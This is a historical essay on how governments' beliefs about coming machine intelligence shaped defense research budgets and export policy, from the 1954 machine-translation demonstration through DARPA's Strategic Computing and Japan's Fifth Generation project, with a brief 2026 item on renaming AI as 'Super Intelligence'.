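# How state beliefs about imminent machine intelligence have shaped defense programs, from the 1950s to 2026

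## State beliefs about machine intelligence and how they reach a defense budget

Robert Kahn directed computer research at DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. In May 1983 he drafted a spending plan subtitled "A Program to Develop Super Intelligent Computers with Application to Critical Defense Problems" (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," but he kept the definition of AI already in US law (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

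Between those two dates, and for three decades before the first, governments repeatedly acted on the belief that intelligent machines were close or that a rival was about to have them. They paid for research, bought equipment and limited what companies could sell abroad. Sometimes the machines came decades late, and sometimes officials expected little and the technology advanced faster than they had predicted. Each episode raises the question of whether the belief changed what a government spent, bought or banned, or only gave officials a new way to describe what they would have done anyway.

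A capability belief is what officials believe, or say they believe, about what machines can do now or will do by a given date. It is inflated if it overstates what the technology could do by that date, and deflated if it understates it. For example, a forecast of reliable speech recognition within ten years is inflated if the work takes thirty.

Kahn expected too much of machine intelligence, the 1980s term for computers that see, understand speech, reason and plan. He also missed, or at least underrated, the personal computer, which most of DARPA's researchers held in contempt. Competition in the personal computer market later paid for far more research than the roughly $1 billion DARPA spent on his program.

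### Who holds a state belief

A statement that "the Pentagon believed" something usually refers to a handful of people who disagreed with one another. Kahn's plan, for example, grew into Strategic Computing, DARPA's 1983–1993 program to reach machine intelligence through chips, computer architecture and AI software. The program's backers never settled on one view of it.

Program managers and the heads of research offices stand closest to the technology. Kahn thought that all three of his fields were ready to yield results, but he would not say which products would appear or when. He argued that this would be like asking Lewis and Clark in advance what they were going to find. His superior, DARPA director Robert Cooper, shared his optimism but wanted specific weapons with deadlines, because DARPA had to show Congress a payoff when requesting hundreds of millions of dollars. The military customers,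 admirals and generals, had even narrower interests. Roland and Shiman judged that they were unlikely to endorse research on chip design but might support a machine that helped a pilot hit a target.

Legislators got much of their view from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whom DARPA had long funded and who told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable. Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, warned Cooper that Japan would do to American computing what it had done to American cars, and urged him to spend well above the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Intelligence analysts ordinarily estimate what a foreign country can build, but Cooper and Kahn also traveled to Japan to see for themselves, and came home much less worried than Congress was.

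Heads of government can bind the most people, even though they know the least detail. In December 2026, Trump called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term" than "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), and some agencies have kept saying "AI".

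These people differ partly because they hear different evidence. A program manager listens to researchers, who know the field best and whose budgets depend on the answer. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, said of DARPA's computing office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." They also face different consequences for mistakes. An officer has to use the equipment in the field, and a member of Congress has to explain to voters why another country developed the technology first.

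A government's own advisers can doubt its beliefs about AI without changing its course. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the Mitre Corporation, served on the Pentagon panel that reviewed the military uses of Strategic Computing. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA's planners supposed. Their dissent appeared deep in a December 1984 report, a year after Congress had approved the program.

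A large program can go ahead without any shared belief behind it. Roland and Shiman found people who saw Strategic Computing as an AI program, a supercomputer program, an answer to Japan, a front for missile defense, or "a pot of money." A quotation from one official is therefore weak evidence of what a government believed.

### Sincere beliefs, useful beliefs and beliefs about rivals

Officials also say things they do not believe. In October 1981, the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a program to build parallel computers based on logical inference. Cooper and Kahn judged Japan to be far behind the United States and on the wrong technical path, but Cooper still presented Japan as a threat on Capitol Hill. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted.

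Cooper's admission calls for some caution because he made it after the Japanese threat had faded, when having seen through it made him look good. DARPA commissioned the history that records the admission but then withdrew its money, and the two historians never gained full access to the agency's files. They did check interviews against documents, many of them from former employees' garages and attics, and Cooper's account fits what they report of other DARPA staff who made the trip.

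Motives are hard to judge because sincerity and self-interest often go together. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was alarmed enough by the Japanese plan to write to the presidents of computer companies and lobby the Pentagon's advisers. His laboratory also depended largely on the kind of grant he was asking for, though nothing suggests that he was pretending. A better test is whether an official says the same thing in private as in public, and whether he acts on it even when doing so could hurt him. Cooper fails that test on Japan but does much better on the promise of the technology, since he tied his agency's reputation to delivering military products by specific dates.

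Beliefs about a rival can also change independently of beliefs about the technology. Cooper and Kahn thought highly of the machines but did not consider Japan much of a rival. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. Eight months later he cited the Soviet Union instead, but the three fields of research stayed the same.

Fear of a rival can keep a program funded even when officials have little confidence in the technology. An official who gives a machine one chance in ten of working may still pay for the research rather than let another country find out first. This can be good reasoning, but it makes the belief hard to correct. Officials can learn something about the technology from a failed demonstration at home, but they learn much less about a foreign program whose announcements are public and whose failures may be secret.

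### From belief to budget

A government that believes machine intelligence is coming can pay for research, buy systems, or restrict access to the technology, and each requires a different belief. To fund research, it need only believe that something might work within some years. To buy a system, it must believe that the system works now, or will by the delivery date, when ordinary soldiers use it. To restrict access, for instance through an export control (a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad), it must believe that the technology matters to a rival and that the rival cannot easily get it elsewhere.

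The consequences of error also differ between research, procurement and export controls. A government that overestimates machine intelligence wastes money on research but can put an unready weapon into service, and if it imposes a needless export ban, its own firms lose customers. A government that underestimates machine intelligence underfunds research that would have succeeded, delays useful purchases, or writes export controls after the knowledge has spread.

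In the United States, the research route has often run through DARPA, which pays universities and companies to do the work. President Dwight Eisenhower created the agency, originally called ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Part of its early job was to restrain the armed services, one of which had proposed a base on the moon. During the 1960s it turned to promoting risky technology so that no other country would surprise the United States.

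DARPA is a small agency. In 1981 it had 147 employees, about half of them program managers, and a budget of $576.2 million, under 4 percent of what the Pentagon spent on research and development. But it provided most of the nation's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). What a few people in one office believed about machine capabilities could therefore steer most of the country's work in the field.

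Those few people still have to persuade others, as the history of Strategic Computing shows. Kahn took the idea to Cooper. Cooper took it to his superior, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research, who asked the Defense Science Board, a body of outside advisers, to study military applications. Before the plan was finished, Cooper also discussed the idea privately with influential members of Congress and learned that they would support it if it had a clear military purpose. The plan then went through the annual budget process, in which the president sends Congress a budget request, the armed services committees question officials about it, and Congress passes an appropriations act that provides the money. President Ronald Reagan signed the act that covered Strategic Computing on December 8, 1983.

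Congress approves defense funding one year at a time. The backers of a ten-year program must therefore persuade committees every year of the belief behind it, even as the committees' members change and their attention shifts to other issues.

A project that wins research funding may never deliver a machine to the military. DARPA aims to carry an idea as far as a proof of concept. A military service or a manufacturer must then take it over, a step Pentagon officials call transition. The service must find money for further engineering, then buy the product with procurement funds, which Congress votes separately from research funds. A service can also decline. None would take up DARPA's early work on stealth technology, so the agency paid for prototypes itself. Cooper thought the services simply preferred to let DARPA pay until all the risk was gone, though their refusal also looks like doubt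 about the technology.

This arrangement explains much of the quarrel between Kahn and Cooper. Kahn wanted to strengthen the technology base, meaning general research that may serve many uses, and trusted that applications would follow. Cooper wanted specific applications to drive the research. Kahn's approach gives a skeptical legislator little to check, while Cooper's produces a list of dated promises, and the legislator can cite every missed date as a reason to cut the budget.

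### Rules and learned models

Officials' reasonable beliefs about machine intelligence depended on the kind of AI available at the time. In the early 1980s that was mainly the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules written by hand from the knowledge of human specialists. A programmer might interview an aircraft mechanic and write down a rule such as "if the hydraulic pressure is falling and the pump is running, then suspect a leak." When the facts the program has match a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and adds a conclusion, which may trigger other rules.

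Expert systems in 1983 held about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA's planners estimated that a robot scout vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and 7,000 firings a second. These figures made machine intelligence look like a matter of tripling the number of rules and making computers roughly a hundred times as fast, and both seemed within reach. The estimate left out the hard part, which is whether anyone can write rules for everything a vehicle meets on open ground.

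Learned models are built from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers set up a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed it examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the function can also handle many cases that were not among the examples. A language model learns in this way to predict the next piece of text, and further training enables it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, consists of learned models.

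The National Research Council traces many abilities of 1990s speech recognition systems to early work by statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists, many of whom did not think of themselves as AI researchers. An official who watched only expert systems could have missed their work.

The two methods also give officials different evidence of what a system can do. A reviewer can read an expert system's rules and see what it lacks, but developers cannot determine a learned model's abilities from its parameters in the same way. They rely heavily on tests, which can miss an ability as easily as exaggerate one.

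### Four questions for every case

The cases from the 1950s to 2026 differ in country, technology and scale. The same four questions make them comparable.

1. What did officials believe, and on what evidence? In the late 1970s many researchers held that AI had disappointed only because computers were too weak. One estimate that Roland and Shiman cite put the human brain at 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, against about 2 × 10^7 for computers of the day, a gap of fifty billion times. Kahn's draft of May 1983 aimed at machines 1,000 to 10,000 times faster at the functions that intelligent military systems needed. If the estimate was right, complete success would still have left them millions of times short. It may well have been wrong, and a useful machine need not match a brain, but then it was poor evidence for optimism as well.

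2. What did the belief change? The answer requires a guess at what would have happened without it. Kahn wanted more money for computer research from the time he took over his office in 1979, two years before Japan announced anything. Alarm about Japan cannot explain why he wanted the program, though it may explain why Congress paid for it.

3. What did the technology deliver, by the promised date and for the promised use? Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence. It did produce valuable advances in computing, which count in any verdict on the money but do not make the original forecast correct.

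4. What corrected the belief? It might be a failed demonstration, a budget cut, the collapse of a rival's program, or a success that came from somewhere officials were not looking. They may never announce a change of mind. DARPA's managers gave up machine intelligence as a goal by adopting another, "high performance computing," and carried on with much the same strategy.

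## Early cycles of alarm, funding and cuts, 1954–1979

### Machine translation of Russian

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed English translations. The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times the next day. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* quotes a forecast by Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's side of the project, that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be translating between several languages in important fields.

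The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings, and six rules. Numbered tags on the dictionary entries determined when the computer applied each rule. For example, Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order from English. The entry for *mayor* carried tag 110, which made the computer look back for a word with tag 21. *Gyeneral* had that tag, so the computer printed the two words in reverse. Other tags determined which meaning of a word the computer printed. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of," and a tag on *nauka*, "science," made the computer print "of."

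Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration gave him little basis for this, because his team had built the system around the sixty or so sentences it translated, most of them short statements about chemistry. But he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" and warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for a decade of further work on machine translation, most of it aimed at reading Soviet science. In 1964, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to advise them on this research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts the agencies' total spending at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from Defense, $6.6 million from the foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The Air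 Force's share rose from $400,000 in fiscal 1956 to $1.5 million in fiscal 1959. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks actual spending on translation research in the United States was nearer $12–13 million, since much of the Air Force money seems to have gone into computer equipment.

It is hard to say how much of this funding the demonstration brought in. A Defense Department official had already said at an MIT conference in June 1952 that his department would probably fund such projects, so the demonstration may mainly have made an existing intention easier to defend.

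By the early 1960s, machines were translating real scientific text, but poorly. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962 and had to hire people to correct them. The corrected versions took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran its own machine, also with human editors, and took an average of 109 days per document. The machine's uncorrected output turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics." In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts worked 21 percent more slowly and understood 29 percent less than people reading human translations.

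ALPAC also compared the cost of translating 1,000 Russian words, which was $40 for government staff, $36 for the Air Force's machine and editors, and $33 for a contractor. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that hired specialists to translate from home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Its price per 1,000 Russian words would be somewhat higher, because Russian has no articles and an English translation usually runs longer than the original. Science editors who ranked samples without knowing their source also tended to prefer the service's translations to the Air Force's.

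The committee's most damaging finding was that the agencies had not only overestimated machine translation but had also set out to relieve a shortage of translators that did not exist. The research service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC found no intelligence organization that wanted more money for human translation, and it heard that analysts could not keep up with the material they already had.

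Hutchins objects that ALPAC used the readable sentences of the 1954 demonstration as a benchmark for later general-purpose systems, some still experimental, that were translating unprepared text. The comparison was unfair to those systems, but it shows how little the demonstration could have told an official about general translation. Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian translation and ignoring business and other languages, and on that point ALPAC's pessimism went further than its evidence.

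The ALPAC report concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation," but it recommended that the government support the computer study of language as a science. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year. The public took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Large-scale American funding stopped for about twenty years, according to Hutchins, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in the subject.

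ALPAC did not cause every cut. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had ended before the report came out. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Still, the response to ALPAC is the clearest early case of a government cutting its support on technical and economic grounds. Officials had a forecast with a specific date, a product they could test and a cheaper alternative to compare it with.

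### The cybernetics gap

American officials had no such test for Soviet machines, which they knew mostly from Soviet publications. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press attacked it in the early 1950s as a "pseudo-science." After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists took it up and stretched the word to cover computers, mathematical models and economic planning. In October 1961 the Communist Party listed cybernetics in its new program among the sciences that would help build communism. Advocates of cybernetics proposed a national network of computer centers to manage the whole economy.

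The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics, a few years after American officials had overestimated Soviet forces in the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap." On October 15, 1962, the branch's head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the secretary of defense, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries with "self-teaching computers." If the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished." Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reconstructs the episode from Schlesinger's papers and other archives, and notes that Ford was speaking as a private citizen and that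 the CIA had taken no official position.

The agency's own reports were more measured but still overestimated Soviet progress. In July 1964 the CIA (1964) judged that Soviet research on artificial intelligence was about as advanced as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. It relied chiefly on published Soviet literature. Much of its case rested on official encouragement, the caliber of the scientists, their seminars and their unusual freedom to argue about whether machines think, all of which were reasons to expect results rather than evidence of them. The CIA also conceded that Soviet work on machine planning was at a very early stage.

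Two years later, the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted more than 100 computer centers that analysts had not seen before. It suggested that some might join several thousand others in a "Unified Information Network," but described the research for the network as "still at an early stage."

The American analysts had mistaken the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy, and the Soviets had built little of what they announced. Soviet computer centers rarely had more than one machine, and no network linked them. The Moscow institute responsible for designing the economic network got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school because it had no building of its own. Its first network consisted of two computers. The defense ministry was building its own network but refused to share it. Officials who stood to lose power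 to an automated planning system stalled the reform with reviews and reorganizations until it failed.

In November 1962 President Kennedy sought a second opinion, telling his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to form a panel. Its members included John Pierce, later the chairman of ALPAC, and the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had already written that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the combined efforts of American corporations doing the same kind of work. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also took part, later called the CIA's document "a fairy story" and remarked that a frightening report would have brought American AI all the money it could use. The panel's skepticism is more believable because some of those involved were arguing against their own interest.

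The panel broke up after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, and the CIA kept issuing warnings. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

American spending on AI rose sharply from 1963, but the scare over Soviet cybernetics does not explain the timing well. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had opened its computing office in 1962, and the office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, had published his case for close cooperation between people and computers in 1960. He presented the work to the Pentagon as a way to improve military command and control. According to Baltic Worlds, the scare drew science administrators' attention to computing but also linked the word "cybernetics" with communism, which made work under that name harder to fund. Fear of the Soviet Union may have helped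 the budget a little, but Licklider would have wanted the program anyway.

### ARPA's open-ended money and its limits

Licklider and his immediate successors funded people and laboratories and asked for few specific results. Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, recalled that "there was no way to spend that much money," so his group built machines and avoided choosing between projects. Licklider believed that AI would be central to command and control but gave no date, so nobody could show that he was wrong, and the money continued as long as ARPA's managers trusted the researchers.

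Congress ended that arrangement in 1969, during the Vietnam War, with the Mansfield amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The amendment's supporters worried about the military's hold over university science, and their reasons had nothing to do with AI.

The immediate effect was to reduce AI researchers' freedom more than their funding. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, was already turning AI into a formal program with its own budget line, which invited questions from the Pentagon and Congress. According to the National Research Council, funding for the leading centers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. But researchers now had to file interim reports and explain what the military would get from their work.

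A more technical challenge came from Britain in 1973, when Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, surveyed AI for the country's research council and found little to praise, especially in robotics. He argued that the field's successes belonged to older disciplines. Lighthill had no expertise in AI, and his conclusions rested on judgment rather than tests. The Pentagon nonetheless set up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. The institute's robot, Shakey, had disappointed its sponsors, but work on it had produced lasting methods for planning and machine vision.

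The American panel's work informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who became DARPA's director in 1975. Heilmeier put a set of questions to anyone who wanted money:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- If it works, who will care?
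- What are the risks, what will it cost, and how long will it take?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether you have succeeded?

These questions are much easier to answer for a project with a known goal than for research whose results cannot yet be predicted. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of DARPA's computing program in the early 1970s to 42 percent in fiscal 1980. The amendment and Heilmeier's reforms both pushed the agency away from basic research, so the figures cannot show how much of the shift was political and how much reflected doubts about the research itself.

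### Speech understanding and the disputed test

One AI program of the period did have targets from the beginning. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts launched Speech Understanding Research to build a computer that could follow continuous speech. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Licklider and Allen Newell, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers, in a quiet room and on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for five more.

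In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy, the system that came closest to the goals. Its designers had compiled every sentence that its grammar allowed into a single network of sounds. Given a recording, the program searched for the path through the network that best matched it. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 percent of its test sentences, which formally met the target of less than 10 percent.

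The planners had never fully settled how to run the tests. They had specified the number of words but not how freely a speaker could combine them. If only a few words can follow each word, the computer has far fewer possibilities to tell apart, and a small error rate means less. Researchers and DARPA managers argued over whether Harpy had met the goals or only their wording. Another system, built jointly by two contractors, never went through the tests. Some managers concluded that the program had failed, and DARPA ended it without paying for the second five years.

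This cut did follow a technical result, though not a clear one. DARPA was right that practical speech recognition was still far off. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the program at Carnegie Mellon, later built a 1,000-word system at IBM that took about an hour to decode one sentence. But their approach, which relied on the statistics of sounds and word sequences, eventually worked. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company began selling a program that recognized continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

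DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

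## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the rival programs it prompted, 1981–1992

### A computer for the 1990s

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, or MITI, invited foreign scientists to Tokyo to hear its plan for a new kind of computer. People would talk to it in ordinary language or show it pictures, and it would work out answers from a store of knowledge. These abilities would set the fifth generation of computers apart from the first four, which had differed from one another in their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of transistors.

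About a hundred people from universities, government laboratories and companies had worked on the plan since 1979, according to Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, which relays an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. JIPDEC, a nonprofit computing center with government and industry backing, ran the study. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) set 1990 as the date for a prototype and gave targets for it:

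- translate between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, leaving the rest to human editors, at no more than 30 percent of the cost of human translation
- take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and correct the speaker's mistakes
- answer questions in professional fields, using at least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules
- perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second

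The planners knew that machine translation had already disappointed people, and they admitted that programs for understanding language still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. They partly blamed researchers who lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, and partly the labor of preparing data. But they considered weak computers the most serious obstacle, so their plan for machine intelligence became a plan to build faster machines.

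### One logical inference

The project's researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer searches for whatever follows from them. They started with Prolog, a language that European researchers had developed in the 1970s. A very small Prolog program might contain two facts and a rule:

```
parent(aiko, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
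```

The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Aiko's grandchildren, the computer matches the question to this rule, which gives it two smaller questions: who is Aiko's child, and who is that person's child? It matches the first to the fact about Ken and the second to the fact about Yuki, and answers "Yuki." Each match counts as one logical inference, so this answer took three.

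Engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. JIPDEC estimated that one inference took 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions and that existing computers managed 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. Even the low end of the target was a thousand times the speed of the fastest of these computers. The planners hoped to reach it with about a thousand processors working in parallel. Logic programs seemed to suit this arrangement because they could split up a search. To find the grandchildren of a woman with five children, for example, five processors could each look for the children of one of them at the same time.

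A thousandfold gain in speed improves a program's reasoning less than one might expect. If a program must try ten rules at each step, every further step multiplies the work by ten, so a machine a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

### Why foreigners saw a threat

Japanese companies had recently come to dominate the market for memory chips, helped by a research program that MITI coordinated. In *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, Hewitt (2009) argues that the ministry hoped to repeat this success across the whole computer industry and to answer the charge that Japan only copied American inventions. Gordon Bell, a leading American computer designer, dated a "deep and continuing concern about American competitiveness" in chips and computers to the project's announcement in October 1981.

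The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who told Congress that reasoning machines were inevitable, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, and that a country that could manufacture machines to reason with it would gain an advantage in every industry that used them. They doubted that Japan would reach all its goals in ten years, but thought that even a partial success, if well engineered, could let Japanese companies capture the market before anyone else had a product. They wanted the United States to respond with a national center for knowledge technology.

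This argument benefited from not depending on Japan's most extravagant promises, but its comparison with chips was weak. Buyers already knew what they wanted from a memory chip, and Japanese companies won by making it cheaply and reliably. Nobody had yet shown that customers wanted an inference machine, and manufacturing skill could not establish whether they did. Feigenbaum also had a stake in the answer because he had helped found companies that sold expert systems.

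The plan was largely about Japan's domestic problems. JIPDEC expected the new computers to raise productivity in farming, fishing, offices and public services, save energy, and help care for an aging population. Its main committee included professors, computer makers, the telephone company, a bank and a shipbuilder. Some of JIPDEC's hopes were far-fetched, such as the suggestion that computers might help Japan grow all its own food. It also wanted developers to take great care to stop rulers from using computers as "a tool for governing people."

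Foreign readers were right that Japan wanted to lead. JIPDEC wrote that the country should stop chasing more advanced nations, and it expected the project to provide "bargaining power." But MITI also invited foreign institutes to take part and presented interim results at international conferences, which suggests that it was not preparing a surprise.

Some of the first foreigners to comment in public, on a panel at the Tokyo conference, had other worries (minutes in JIPDEC 1982). C. Read, who ran a research organization for the British banks and advised Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher on information technology, feared unemployment and surveillance. Speaking for himself, he had "grave reservations" about the plan unless the Japanese also studied how people should use the machines. J.-L. Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, agreed with most of the goals but asked whether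 a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results.

The alarm was partly justified, because Japan had beaten foreign companies in an important part of the electronics industry. But the claim that it would do the same with reasoning machines rested on targets that nobody knew how to meet.

### Britain, Europe and American industry respond

In 1983 Britain approved the Alvey program, named after John Alvey, the telecommunications engineer who led the committee that proposed it. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher 1987) describes a five-year program costing £350 million. The committee wanted the government to pay 90 percent of the cost of some projects. Ministers refused because they thought companies would not commit to work that cost them so little. They limited public funding of industrial work to 50 percent and put the government's total share at around £200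 million, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

Alvey paid companies and universities to do joint research before competing over products. Its four main fields were "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (mostly expert systems), software engineering, chips, and human-computer interaction. The trade department, the Ministry of Defence and the Science and Engineering Research Council jointly funded it (Hansard 1988). The research council, under an earlier name, had commissioned the Lighthill report, which found little to praise in AI. Ten years later the council was helping to fund AI again, although the technology had changed less than expectations of what Japan might do with it.

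The military had a limited part in Alvey. The defense ministry spent £2.8 million on the program in the 1984–85 financial year and planned to spend £10.3 million in the next (Hansard 1985). The planned amount would be about a quarter of the government's annual spending on Alvey if its £200 million were spread evenly over five years. Little of the ministry's money can have gone to software engineering. In October 1985 the trade minister Geoffrey Pattie told Parliament that the government expected to put £40 million into about 85 software projects, none of them specifically for defense. By then, the ministry's only involvement in these projects had been to supervise a £10,000 academic study that it did not fund (Hansard 1985).

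These figures leave out some of what the military stood to gain. The year before, Pattie had said that most of the fifty or so companies then in the program did both civil and defense work (Hansard, 1984). A company could later use what it learned from a civil project in a weapon, and no budget line would show it.

The European Community began the main phase of its own program, ESPRIT, in 1984. The planned five-year budget was 1.5 billion European currency units, the Community's unit of account, half from the Community and half from the participants. The money went to chips, software, advanced information processing, office systems and factory automation. ESPRIT required companies from different countries to work together because its planners thought Europe's national computer companies were too small to compete with American and Japanese ones. AI was a modest part of the program, and Europe's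 computer industry would have had the same problem without Japan's Fifth Generation project.

In 1982, competing US electronics companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* calls it the country's first for-profit research consortium and attributes its founding to Japanese gains in electronics. Its president was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. According to *Cooperation is key*, an interview with Inman, thirteen companies invested in its projects in return for a three-year lead in using the results, and they hoped to dominate the supercomputer market in the 1990s.

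MCC was a private venture, but it needed the government's tolerance because American antitrust law made cooperation between competitors risky. Congress reduced that risk in 1984 with a law on joint research. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, began the same year. Its staff set out to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. Cyc's founders thus saw the main obstacle as missing knowledge rather than the slow hardware that JIPDEC's planners had blamed.

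Bivens (1985) recalled in *Computer consortium on course* that the consortium had opened with great fanfare. A little more than a decade after opening, it was close to collapse, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. But companies in many industries had copied its form, and the IC² Institute counts more than 200 later consortia.

The Soviet Union had a smaller counterpart called START, a three-year project begun in 1985 that brought together researchers from several institutes to work on new kinds of computers. Its Novosibirsk group built Kronos, a 32-bit workstation that was useful to Soviet programmers but could not reason.

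Strategic Computing, which DARPA's director promoted to Congress partly by citing Japan, was the most military of the responses and came with the firmest promises about machine intelligence. The other programs were less exposed to a mistaken forecast about AI because they spent much of their money on chips and software, where companies outside Japan had trouble competing whether or not the Fifth Generation succeeded.

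### What Japan spent and built

MITI created the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology, or ICOT, in April 1982 to run the project. In 1986 the Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to 'thinking' computer* reported that the project had ten years and $400 million. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final cost as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million.

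The project's budget and final cost are close in dollars only because the yen rose sharply in between. At the 1982 exchange rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, the final cost would be nearer $220 million. Western accounts have often given a figure of $850 million, which seems to assume that Japanese companies would match the government's money, but according to Furukawa, MITI paid for everything.

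MITI never had a guaranteed ten-year budget for the project and had to negotiate with the finance ministry every year. It spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and 21 billion on the three after that. An added eleventh year cost 3.6 billion.

ICOT first built workstations that ran Prolog one step at a time, then found that Prolog had no good way to express many activities happening at once. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler language, Guarded Horn Clauses, in which a program tests the conditions on several rules, commits to one whose conditions hold, and drops the others. This made it much easier to divide work among processors. But the program could no longer go back and try the dropped rules, so programmers had to write that kind of search themselves. ICOT based its main language, KL1, on Ueda's design.

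By 1992 the project had produced five models of parallel inference machine, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society. The largest had 512 processors, about half the number planned. Speeds reached about 150 million inferences per second, near the bottom of the target range. Furukawa expected that a machine filling a large cabinet could reach the top of the range, a billion, by about 2000.

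The machines divided work well among their processors. ICOT reported that its theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. That is 86 percent of the maximum possible speedup, and few parallel computers of the time did as well on such irregular problems. However, the baseline was a single ICOT processor, so the result did not show customers how the machine compared with a commercial computer.

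### Why nobody bought the machines

ICOT made its software available to outsiders, but running it properly required one of the institute's own machines. A version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning KL1 but could not run large programs. ICOT had no plan to give outsiders a practical version for the computers they already owned until 1993, after the main project had ended.

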